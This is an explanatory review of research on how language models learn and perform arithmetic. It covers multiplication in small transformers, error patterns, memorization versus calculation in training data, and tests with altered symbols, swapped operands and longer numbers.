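If the first and last digits of a product are easy and the middle ones are hard, a model learning to multiply should learn the outer digits first. Bai and colleagues saw this in a very small, two-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models. They trained it only on questions and answers, using 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers with the digits written units first.

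The model soon learned the units, the tens and the leading digit, and later the hundreds. It never learned the four digits from the thousands to the millions. It got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of whole products. A version with 12 layers did no better.

A model of the same small size got 100% when its training examples at first included written working, which the researchers then removed a few tokens at a time until only the question and answer remained. The small network therefore had enough capacity to multiply, but it did not learn the method through ordinary training. The researchers found that the successful model's first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text. The second layer then collected the pairs needed for each digit of the answer. The failed model had not learned to connect the answer's middle digits to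 all the operand digits they depend on.

The researchers then returned to training without written working, but also trained the model to predict each column's total, including the carry. This raised accuracy to 99%. They acknowledge that the fix is specific to multiplication.

These experiments used tiny models, so they don't show that large ones face the same barrier. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% accuracy after fine-tuning. They count that as a failure to learn multiplication fully, but it is far above 1%.

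*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes their diagnosis. It argues that distant digits have to interact only because the problem is written in a line. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication uses only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. This is a good argument that multiplication is not inherently a long-range problem, but it helps less with existing language models, which read and write text in a line.

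### Near misses

Larger models that answer directly often come very close. Sato, who found GPT-5.2's error on 127 × 82, also tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, an older family of open models, on every product up to 99 × 99. The third column below shows how far each model got before its first error, measured by the larger operand.

| Model | Products right, % | Every product right up to | Errors off by 10, 20, … or 100, % |
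|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 55.0 | 0 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75.9 | 20 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 79.3 | 15 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.2 | 22 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.1 | 26 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.6 | 33 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 98.6 | 42 | 90 |

The two largest models have the same accuracy, but the 72B model gets further before its first mistake. That measure is unstable because it depends on a single error. With four other prompt wordings, the 14B model's figure ranged from 31 to 43.

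An error of 10, 20 or 30 leaves the units digit correct. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, answered 1006 instead of 986 for 34 × 29. By chance, about one in ten wrong answers within 100 of the truth would have the correct units digit, so the rates in the last column are very high. Sato takes them as indirect evidence that larger models use something like long multiplication. However, a model that estimated the size of the answer and worked out the units digit separately would make the same errors.

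Bolton and colleagues examined wrong digits at each position in the answer. They gave five small open models 16,991 multiplication problems as bare equations and allowed at most ten tokens for each answer. The last column of the table shows how often a wrong tens digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one.

| Model | Products right, % | Wrong tens digits with the right parity, % |
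|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4 | 67.9 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 28.8 | 44.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0 | 45.2 |

Four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity, so random errors would match the correct digit's parity about 44% of the time. Gemma's and Llama's errors match at about that rate, and Qwen3.5-2B's match far more often. For 99 × 55 = 5445, a typical Qwen3.5-2B error would be 5425 or 5465, which keep the tens digit even, rather than 5435.

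Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself, but they did not test this by examining the model's internals. A model could get the units digit and the parity of the tens digit right without knowing the exact product. Both follow from the product's remainder when divided by 20, which depends only on the operands' remainders when divided by 20.

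It is unclear why only the Qwen models behave this way. Llama reads up to three digits as one token, but it didn't show the effect even with spaces between the digits. Gemma reads single digits and doesn't show it either. Bolton and colleagues suggest that Gemma and Llama may be too inaccurate for a pattern to appear. That is probably not the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of three-digit products right, yet 91% of its wrong hundreds digits still had the correct parity.

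Gemma's accuracy fell as the number of digit products rose. It solved 40% of two-digit by two-digit problems (4 digit products), 18% of two by three (6), 11.6% of two by four (8), 2.6% of three by three (9) and 0.8% of three by four (12). Answer length alone doesn't explain the drop from two by four to three by three, because both give answers of five or six digits.

### Why the carry account doesn't fit

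In addition problems, errors cluster where the carry potential is close to a whole number. Bolton and colleagues applied the formula for this pattern to Qwen3.5-2B's two-digit products, and it fitted worse than a flat line would (R² = −1.74).

One likely reason is that, besides making carry errors, the model can get a digit product wrong or add the products incorrectly, and any of these mistakes can change the same digit.

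The carry potential also varies much more in multiplication. With three addends it always stays below 3, but in 99 × 99 the tens column totals 9 × 9 + 9 × 9 + 8 = 170, so the carry potential is 17. Wen and colleagues found that the noise in a model's estimate grew when it had more numbers to add. If the noise also grows with the column total, it could exceed the gap between whole numbers, and errors would be spread over all values instead of clustering near whole numbers.

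Carries still seem to matter in the leading columns. Of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits, 64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by one, as a wrong carry would produce. Only the largest problems reach those columns, so these figures are based on fewer errors.

### Scores by digit count

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, propose a single measure of difficulty called arithmetic load, which is the total number of digits in the two operands times the number of those digits that aren't zero. For 47 × 36 it is 4 × 4 = 16, and for 40 × 22 it is 4 × 3 = 12. For two n-digit numbers without zeros it is 4n², four times the number of digit products.

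The curve fitted to each model's results gives the chance of a correct answer as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z falls steadily as the load grows. For GPT-5.4, z = 11.08 − 0.161 × load. The table gives the accuracies these curves imply for typed numbers without zeros. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

| Model | 3 × 3 digits (load 36), % | 4 × 4 digits (load 64), % | 5 × 5 digits (load 100), % |
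|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99 | 68 | 1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 98 | 67 | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97 | 72 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 18 | Under 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 | 21 | Under 1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 86 | 18 | Under 1 |

For most of the models, load accounts for about half or more of the variation in results, but it is a crude measure. A one-digit number times a seven-digit number has a load of 64, the same as two four-digit numbers, but it takes fewer than half as many digit products. Balter and colleagues describe load as a proxy that doesn't always rank problems correctly.

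They also presented the same 10,000 problems as typed text, images and, for some models, audio. The models read or heard the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, so most of the errors came from the calculation. Format mattered more for some models than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell to 50% at a load of 53 or 54 in every format, while Grok 4.20's fell to 50% at a load of 70 for typed digits and 51 for pictures of number words.

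Another experiment trained the two Qwen models further on worked examples of either long multiplication, splitting a number into parts, or rounding and then correcting. Across 864 comparisons with the original models, 5 wrong answers became right and 230 right answers became wrong. The only recurring mistake identified was leaving out a partial product, and no dropped carries were found. Training on the format of worked examples, without a particular method, also did mostly harm.

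Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't fit the table. It made no errors up to a load of 100 and started making them only at about 360, with problems such as 1632178320 × 5683473970. It also wrote at least ten times as many tokens as any other model, so much of its lead probably comes from writing out more working. Kreitner and colleagues saw a similar gap between GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and GPT-5 with maximal reasoning.

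Informal tests show a similar pattern. *LLM Mental Math* (2025) asks models for seven products, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, five times each. In the original run, described in *are llms any good at mental math*, the average scores from the shortest product to the longest were 96%, 86%, 66%, 58%, 24%, 10% and 0%. The zero is unreliable because JavaScript had rounded the reference answer to the longest problem. In the June 2026 update, which used the corrected answer, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right. Seven fixed problems are a small sample, and some of the answers have probably appeared online because the digits follow such regular sequences.

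*Beyond Accuracy* (April 2026) found that leading models were more than 50% accurate when multiplying numbers of up to eight digits, that smaller models' accuracy fell sharply at four, and that all of them failed at 15. Newer models have passed that limit when they can write out their work. In Mohsenvand's test, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product right for numbers of 2 to 20 digits. No published test seems to measure how these models' accuracy changes with digit count when they must answer directly.

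## Checking whether the answers were in the training data

A model can answer 48 + 76 correctly without adding if the problem and its answer appeared often enough in its training data. Each extra digit in both numbers makes 100 times as many problems possible, so memorization is a plausible explanation for short sums but soon becomes impossible as the numbers get longer.

### Counting the possible sums

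The table compares the length of a complete list of sums with the 300 billion tokens that GPT-3 processed in training, assuming about ten tokens per written sum.

| Digit count | Ordered pairs | Tokens to write each sum once | Share of GPT-3's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.00003% |
| 3 | 1 million | 10 million | 0.003% |
| 4 | 100 million | 1 billion | 0.3% |
| 5 | 10 billion | 100 billion | 33% |

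Every two-digit addition problem, with its answer, would fit in a book the length of an ordinary novel. GPT-3 could have stored all of them, so its perfect score on two-digit sums is weak evidence that it could add. For GPT-3 to have seen every five-digit sum, addition problems would have had to make up a third of the text it processed in training, so stored answers can't explain the few five-digit sums it got right. Newer models add numbers of 20 digits or more, and there are 10^40 ordered pairs of 20-digit numbers, too many for any training set to contain.

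Three-digit sums fall in between. A complete list would take up a tiny part of the training text, so GPT-3 could have seen them all, but people have little reason to write most of them down. Counting the possible sums can't show whether the model saw them, so researchers have to search the training text.

### Searching for the test problems

The GPT-3 team searched the model's training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions and 2,000 three-digit subtractions in its test, each in two written forms. For example, it looked for one addition as "556 + 497 =" and as "556 plus 497". It found 17 of the additions (0.85%) and 2 of the subtractions (0.1%).

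With 50 solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 answered about 1,608 of the additions correctly, so these matches could account for at most about 1% of its correct answers. The subtraction result is stronger evidence against recall, because GPT-3 scored higher on subtraction than on addition even though the search found fewer of the subtraction problems.

The search would have missed a problem written without spaces (556+497=1053), in words as "the sum of 556 and 497", as a column sum on a worksheet, in a table, or with the numbers in the opposite order. But recall of whole problems could explain GPT-3's addition score only if these other forms contained nearly a hundred times as many of the test problems as the two forms the team searched for. Including the opposite order would probably only double the number of matches.

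A bigger weakness is that text can help with a problem without containing it. A page with 500 + 400 = 900 and another with 56 + 97 = 153 supply most of what is needed for 556 + 497. Training text can also affect which digits a model tends to write, and a search for exact problems would not detect this. *Benford's Curse* (2025) examined the 22.4 terabytes of text collected to train the open OLMo models and found that small digits are more common in it than large ones. On tasks whose correct answers used all ten digits equally often, the models' answers were skewed in a similar way.

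More recently, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* searched for its own test sums in the data used to train Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a current open model, to follow instructions and reason. Among about 2.6 million records, it found 76 of 98 two-digit sums, 1 of 98 four-digit sums (9999 + 1 = 10000) and none of 98 six-digit sums. Among the responses that finished, the model's accuracy at these lengths was 100%, 82% and 70%, averaged over groups of sums with different runs of carries. Recall of these records could explain many of the correct answers at two digits but almost none at four or six. The search did not cover the far larger body of text from the model's initial training, which could contain some of the longer sums.

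*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches a model's full training data for passages that match parts of its response word for word, usually within about five seconds. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the tool indexes 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. In one example, the model solved a competition problem that required the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10. The line that worked this out as 210 appeared word for word in the data from the last stage of training.

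That is a single example, and it shows that the text was available to the model, not that the model relied on it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against assuming that a match caused the model's output. The tool also isn't designed for short sums, because it avoids clutter by keeping only the longest matches with the least common words, which would often leave out something like 48 + 76 = 124.

### Common numbers and rare numbers

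Razeghi and colleagues tested whether GPT-J was more accurate with numbers that appear often in its training text. That text, the Pile, is a public 800-gigabyte collection of mostly English documents, so the researchers could count how often each whole number of up to six digits appears in it. They compared these counts with GPT-J's accuracy on the small sums and products described earlier.

For each first operand, they averaged GPT-J's accuracy over all the second operands. They then ranked the first operands by frequency and calculated a performance gap:

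gap = accuracy on the most frequent tenth − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

A gap of zero would mean that GPT-J did equally well on both groups. The gap was also calculated from other counts, such as how often the first operand appeared within five words of the correct answer. For 23 × 18, this is how often 23 appeared near 414.

The table gives the gaps in percentage points. The rows marked "#" are for questions that used that symbol to hide the operation, as in "What is 23 # 18?"

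| Task | By first operand, 2 examples | By first operand, 16 examples | By first operand and answer, 2 examples | By first operand and answer, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 77.6 | 73.3 | 89.9 | 82.6 |
| Addition | 16.8 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 31.0 |
| Multiplication with "#" | 14.1 | 39.6 | 14.2 | 42.6 |
| Addition with "#" | 18.1 | 38.5 | 28.3 | 49.9 |

The gap is very large for multiplication. Given two examples in the prompt, GPT-J must have got at least 77.6% of products right for the most common first operands and at most 22.4% for the least common. The gap is smaller for addition, partly because GPT-J got nearly 90% of the sums right, which leaves less room for a difference.

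When "#" replaced the word for the operation, GPT-J got 3.1% of multiplication problems and 7.8% of addition problems right with two examples. The correct answers were concentrated among problems with common numbers. In multiplication, at least 45% of them must have come from problems whose first operand was in the most frequent tenth. Extra examples raised accuracy to 11.0% for multiplication and 26.2% for addition, but also widened the accuracy gaps between common and rare numbers. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that GPT-J failed to infer the operation and may have been matching patterns from its training text.

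They tested the same idea on conversions between units of time, where the gaps were also mostly large. The exception was converting decades to years, which only requires putting a zero on the end of the number. GPT-J got all of these right with 16 examples, so the gap was zero. A gap can therefore disappear when a model has learned a simple rule, but it will also be zero for a model that gets everything right in some other way.

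Razeghi and colleagues conclude that interpreting a reasoning score requires taking the training data into account. They criticize the GPT-3 search for looking only for whole problems, because accuracy also depended on how often a single number appeared in the training data. They think a gap of zero may be necessary to claim that a model reasons, but would not prove it.

The first part of that standard is probably too strict. People who know how to multiply also make fewer mistakes with familiar numbers. A gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar numbers shows that a model's skill is uneven, which could come from unreliable calculation as well as from recall.

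### How the gap grows during training

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released Pythia, a family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, built for this kind of study. They trained all the models on the same data in the same order and saved each one at 154 points in training. They could therefore count how often a number had appeared in a model's training data up to a given point and compare that count with the model's accuracy at that point.

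They repeated the GPT-J test after removing near-duplicate documents from the Pile. The table shows the multiplication gap in percentage points, by first operand, with four solved examples in the prompt.

| Training steps | 1.0 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
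| 91,000 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

Biderman and colleagues describe an abrupt change after 65,000 steps, when accuracy began to follow frequency in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. The change looks more gradual in the multiplication gaps. Both larger models already had gaps of about 30 points at 39,000 steps, and the 12-billion-parameter model's gap grew at every later point in the table.

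Models with 1.0 billion parameters or fewer rarely got answers right, and a model that fails on every number has no gap. The small gap in the 1.0-billion-parameter model therefore does not mean that it treated all numbers alike. The larger models improved first on common numbers, and their accuracy on rare numbers was still lower at the end of training.

### Recall or better-learned numbers

A gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers could arise in at least three ways. A model may have seen more calculations with the common numbers and recall their answers. It may have learned a more precise internal representation of those numbers, which would make any calculation with them more reliable. Or the common numbers may be easier to calculate with.

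Neither study rules out the last explanation. The most common numbers below 100 probably include most of the single digits, and 3 × 27 takes fewer steps than 83 × 27. But the size of the numbers can't explain everything, because GPT-J's accuracy with 23 and with 24 differed by more than 20 points. Razeghi and colleagues say they make no causal claim and may not have eliminated every confounding factor.

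They also report that even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times in the Pile, so GPT-J had plenty of chances to learn all of them. Pairs of numbers are much less common. The multiplication gap was widest when the researchers counted how often the first operand appeared with the answer. This could mean that the model recalled particular products, or that it learned how two numbers are related by seeing them together often. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found an effect of the second kind for facts such as countries and their capitals, but they did not test numbers. In GPT-J, a simple internal representation of a relation consistently formed once its pairs had appeared together about 2,000 times on average.

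More direct evidence that the representation of numbers matters comes from *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025). It studied embeddings, the lists of values into which a model converts each token before it computes anything. In most of the open models it examined, the embeddings of numbers followed a regular wave-like pattern. Some arithmetic errors came from numbers whose embeddings departed from the pattern, and adjusting those embeddings to fit it improved accuracy. The adjustment did not show the models any new sums, so the improvement could not have come from recalling more answers.

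Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove memorized text from OLMo-2 7B. They split some of its weights into components, estimated how much the model's predictions on ordinary text depended on each, and deleted those that mattered least on average. Such components tend to be used for only a few specific passages. The edited model kept 3–16% of its ability to recite memorized text, 66–74% of its score on mathematics tasks, which included two-digit addition and subtraction, and 95–106% of its score on logical reasoning.

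On one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model but calculated 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. The researchers suggest that the model may have memorized the arithmetic problems, or that exact calculation may depend on components that few other tasks use, but their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to trace models' answers to the training documents that influenced them. They used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if one document had counted for slightly more in training. They scored 5 million documents for their effect on two of Cohere's Command R models. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, answered 20 two-step problems such as (7 − 4) × 7, showing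 its working, and other mathematical and factual questions.

For each question, Ruis and colleagues searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. For the smaller model, they found it for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. But for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, the answer to at least one step appeared in documents outside the top 500, so missing calculations don't explain the lower rate. The influential documents often showed similar arithmetic with other numbers, and a document that influenced one problem tended to influence others of the same type.

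This is good evidence against simple lookup, even for sums short enough for the model to have stored. However, influence scores are estimates, and the 5 million documents were only a sample of the training text. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the model might rely on rare documents outside the sample, but think this unlikely because many of the answers were in the sample and had little influence. They also left out the data from the models' later instruction training, where the Olmo-3 search found most of its two-digit sums.

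Early work on longer numbers also suggests that models learn something reusable from ordinary text. Nogueira and colleagues trained two sizes of T5 to add 60-digit numbers. Models pretrained on general text needed about a tenth as many examples to reach 100% accuracy as models trained from scratch. The general text could have contained only a negligible share of those sums, but it could have taught the models what digits are, how people write numbers, or the results of adding single digits.

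Solving a problem can involve both recall and calculation. Someone who adds in columns, for example, recalls that 6 + 7 is 13 and calculates the rest.

### An experiment that would separate them

The most direct test would control how often each number appears in a model's training text, and in what kind of passage. Researchers could randomly assign the 90 two-digit numbers to groups A, B and C, with 30 in each, then edit the text before training a model from scratch. They would remove all calculations that use group B numbers, and remove group C numbers from everything except calculations.

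| Group | In ordinary text | In calculations | Accuracy if the model recalls answers | Accuracy if it depends on how well it represents numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Common | Common | High | High |
| B | Common | Absent | Low | High |
| C | Rare | Common | High | Low |

Random assignment would prevent the common numbers from also being smaller or rounder. The prediction for group C is less certain than the one for group B, because a model could also learn to represent a number well from calculations alone, so group B provides the better test. The researchers also wouldn't have to search for matching sums, because they would know that the model had never seen any.

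Researchers have already done parts of this. Biderman and colleagues resumed training from a model saved late in the process, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and measured how the finished model changed. Doing the same with numbers would probably require a full training run, because a model saved that late would already have seen many of the sums. *Nothing from Something* (2026) filtered all arithmetic and mathematical symbols out of a large web text collection, trained a language model on the rest, and only then taught it arithmetic. This ensures the model has seen no calculations beforehand, but it removes them for every number, so it can't compare one group of numbers with another.

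In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) chose all the training data for a tiny model with 701,000 parameters. They wrote out all 16,384 additions of two seven-digit binary numbers and trained the model on a random three quarters of them. It learned these within 50 passes through the data and was almost as accurate on the quarter left out of training. Multiplication took about 250 passes, with a similar result.

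Maltoni and Ferrara then replaced the answers with random digits, so that the model could learn them only by memorizing. After 1,000 passes, it got only 87.8% of the training problems right and did not improve on the unseen ones. For this model, learning to add was much easier than storing the answers. But it trained only on calculations and saw most of the possible problems, while a large model's training data contains an uneven selection of sums scattered through trillions of words.

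## Changing the problem to see whether a rule was learned

Outside researchers can rarely control a large model's training data, but they can change the questions. Some changes leave the rule for addition the same, so a system that follows the rule should still get the right answer, while one that depends on having seen similar text might not.

| Change | 48 + 76 = 124 becomes |
|---|---|
| Longer numbers | 480215 + 763094 = 1243309 |
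| Swapped operands | 76 + 48 = 124 |
| Unfamiliar symbols | hr + ye = dah, with one letter for each digit |
| Misleading context | A sum written in words that also form an ordinary sentence |

Razeghi and colleagues tested GPT-J on problems with the operator replaced by "#". This is a different kind of test, because the model first has to work out which rule applies.

### Letters in place of digits

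In *Do PhD-level LLMs Truly Grasp Elementary Addition?* (2025), later published as *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues built a set of 100,000 sums with operands of up to 20 digits. They tested more than 30 models and let them write out their working. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

In the altered version, the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c stood for the digits 0 to 9. The prompt contained all 55 sums of two letters, an instruction to add column by column, and two worked examples.

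| Model | Ordinary digits, % correct | Letters, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.4 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.2 | 27.2 |

The abstract gives 7.5% as the highest accuracy when letters replace digits, but six of the eleven models in the main comparison scored higher. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models rely on memorized patterns rather than the rules of addition.

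The drop is far too large to be due to chance, but the two versions differ in more than their symbols. The prompt never states that u means 0, so a model has to work that out or do the whole sum in letters. The letters are also written without spaces, as in dcce for 1996, so a tokenizer may merge several into one token. The letter prompt also prescribed a method, while the prompt with ordinary digits let the model choose its own.

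Modest error rates in individual columns also produce very low scores on long sums. A model that gets 7.5% of ten-digit sums exactly right could be getting about 77% of the columns right. The last two rows of the table suggest that unreliable execution is part of the problem. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model with further training in long reasoning, did worse than Llama 3.3 70B on ordinary digits but almost seven times as well on letters.

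Further training on sums written in letters helped Qwen2.5-7B only when the numbers were short. It got 97% right with one to three digits, 69% with four to six, 23% with seven to nine and 1% with ten to twelve. After this training, it also scored 0% on sums written in ordinary digits, probably because it had started answering everything in letters.

Giving the digits new values was harder than replacing them with letters. Qwen2.5-7B got 1.3% of the shortest sums right when each digit stood for a different digit, compared with 55% when letters stood for digits. The letter score is 29% in another table of the paper, so these figures are rough. People would probably find new values harder too, since they would have to ignore the meanings they know well.

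### Words in place of digits

In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) tested how much such competing meanings matter. Each prompt gave a table that assigned a new symbol to every digit, the plus sign and the equals sign, followed by a sum in those symbols. In one prompt, 34825 + 6071 = became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The researchers accepted the correct answer, 40896, in digits or in the new symbols.

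They used five sums of three to five digits, wrote each one at five levels of meaning, and asked every question ten times. The table shows the percentage of responses with the correct sum. Newer models have since replaced all four.

| Symbols | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings of letters | 94 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Random words | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
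| Words forming a statement | 82 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Words forming a request for a longer text | 60 | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| Words forming a question with a one-word answer | 40 | 94 | 88 | 40 |

GPT-4o attempted the calculation every time, so all its errors were wrong sums. Only the two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, answered the sentence instead of calculating, in at most 10% of responses at any level.

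The falling scores are not strong enough evidence for De Leeuw and colleagues' conclusion that the models have no genuine reasoning ability. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 have identical scores at four of the five levels, which is so unlikely that one set may be a copying error. Each level also has only five different prompts, so one or two awkward sentences could lower a score a lot. And o1 was right every time at four levels and 94% of the time at the other, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to handle new symbols.

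GPT-4o scored 94% on De Leeuw and colleagues' test, which used meaningless strings, but 9.6% on the other test, which used single letters. De Leeuw and colleagues used shorter sums, put a space between symbols and told the model which digit each symbol stood for, so it could translate the problem, add as usual and reply in digits. It seems that GPT-4o could apply what it knew about addition to new symbols when translation was easy, but did badly when it had to add long numbers in the new symbols. The models in Reddy and colleagues' study had a similar weakness with numbers in other scripts.

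### Swapping the operands and stating the rule

Yan and colleagues also asked each question in both orders and found more than 1,700 cases in which a model gave different answers to A + B and B + A. They count this as evidence that the models had not learned that order doesn't matter in addition.

Random errors would also produce mismatches between A + B and B + A. If a model gets 96% of sums right and its errors are independent, it will get exactly one of the two orders right in 2 × 0.96 × 0.04, or 7.7%, of pairs, which is about 3,800 mismatches in 50,000 pairs. Yan and colleagues ran most models with some randomness in token choice, so even repeating the same question would sometimes produce a different answer. A fair test would compare how often the answers to A + B and B + A mismatch with how often the answers to A + B mismatch when it is asked twice.

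A consistent advantage for one order is better evidence. Sun and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2b was more accurate with the longer operand first. Still, some language models can learn to ignore order. Chang, Lin and Wu (2024), in *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, trained models on sums that wrap around at a fixed number, like hours on a clock, and found that they could answer sums whose terms appeared in an order they had not seen. The models could do this even for an invented operation with arbitrary answers, which they could not calculate. They could rely only on the fact that reordering the terms left the answer unchanged.

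Finally, Yan and colleagues added the rule to the prompt, as instructions for adding from right to left with carries and two worked examples. They tried three versions on six small Llama and Qwen models. Another language model, Phi-4, scored how well each response handled the carries, and the scores fell in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 74.5% to an average of 45.0%. When the models had to explain addition in their own words before calculating, three of the six improved.

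The abstract gives 81.2% as the average loss from stating the rule, but the body of the paper gives almost exactly that figure for the switch to letters. The actual effect of stating the rule is smaller and less uniform. It can also be explained without memorized sums, because the rule makes a model write out every column, and a weak model makes more mistakes over that many steps than in its usual, shorter working.

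### The quus argument

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* that passing every one of these tests would still not prove that a model had learned to add. They take their argument from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who asked in his 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus".

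Imagine a person who has never added a number as large as 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. The obvious answer is 125. A sceptic replies that the person may always have meant a different function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if both numbers are below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits plus and quus equally well, so nothing in that record makes 125 right and 5 wrong.

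The same reasoning applies to any finite test. If a model gets a million sums of up to 100 digits right, its answers are consistent with addition, but also with a function that matches addition up to 100 digits and gives 5 for anything longer. Testing longer numbers could rule out that function, but not one that first differs from addition beyond the new limit.

Barman and colleagues consider several replies. One is that a trained model has a disposition to add, meaning that it would give the right sum if asked. They answer that the evidence for this disposition also comes from a limited range, so it could just as well be a disposition to quadd. Another reply is that transformers can in principle carry out any computable procedure, which is true but doesn't show that training has given a particular model the right one.

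Kripke's solution was that people hold one another to a rule by correcting mistakes. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies this to machines and concludes that a system can produce correct sums without following the rule for addition, because a rule-follower takes part in a shared practice of correction and justification. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) treats rules as descriptions of regularities in behaviour, not causes of it. Barman and colleagues object that shared practice settles which answer is correct but doesn't reveal what ability produced it. They add that a benchmark is a fixed record of past judgments, which cannot correct a model the way a community corrects a speaker.

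The argument is sound within its limits, but we learn little from it about language models in particular. Kripke wrote it about people, who have also added only finitely many numbers. If failing to rule out quus meant that a model had no rule, the same would be true of people.

In practice, people set quus aside because it would be strange for anyone to have learned a rule that suddenly changes at 57. Such a change is less strange in a language model, because its training data contained a longest sum and what it learned might not extend to longer ones. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model works like this.

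Knowing how a system works also makes a finite test much stronger. Mohsenvand could fully check a column adder with 242 cases because an ordinary program applied the same step to every column.

### Numbers longer than any in training

Barman and colleagues looked for such a switch by training models themselves, so they knew the longest operand in each model's training sums. They fine-tuned existing models on 50,000 sums and tested them on 2,000 sums of lengths used in training, 2,000 one or two digits longer and 2,000 three or four digits longer. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over three runs.

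| Model | Longest training operand | Familiar lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column labels | 20 digits | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |

Llama-3.2-1B scored 94.4% on sums of familiar lengths but 0.1% on sums one or two digits longer. Random slips can't explain this drop, because a fixed error rate per digit would imply roughly 90% on the longer sums.

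The row with column labels is harder to interpret. Here the model received a signal marking each digit's column, which showed which digits belonged together but gave no information about carrying. Accuracy on the longest sums rose from zero to 34%. Barman and colleagues argue that this supports their case, because the added structure, not the training sums, determined how the model extended what it had learned. But the plain model may have learned to add digits and carry, and failed on longer numbers because it lost track of which digits to pair. Barman and colleagues accept that longer numbers test both skills at once and that their experiments don't fully separate them.

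These are small models specially trained to add. The developers of the largest models do not publish the length of the longest sums in their training data, so outsiders cannot check whether Bie and colleagues' falling curves, which extend to 100 digits, cross a similar boundary.

### Knowing a rule and carrying it out

A person can know how to do long addition and still get a sum wrong. Psychologists and linguists have long distinguished competence (what someone knows) from performance (what they manage on a given occasion). Barman and colleagues allow for this difference, and expect a rule-follower to make gradually more mistakes as numbers grow, because of limits such as memory.

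A wrong answer sometimes shows which of the two failed. *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) includes a sum in base 5, where a column carries when it reaches 5 instead of 10. The correct answer to 411 + 421200 is 422111, but the model answered 422211. A model that had ignored the change of base would have written 421611, so this one was evidently adding in base 5 and got one digit wrong.

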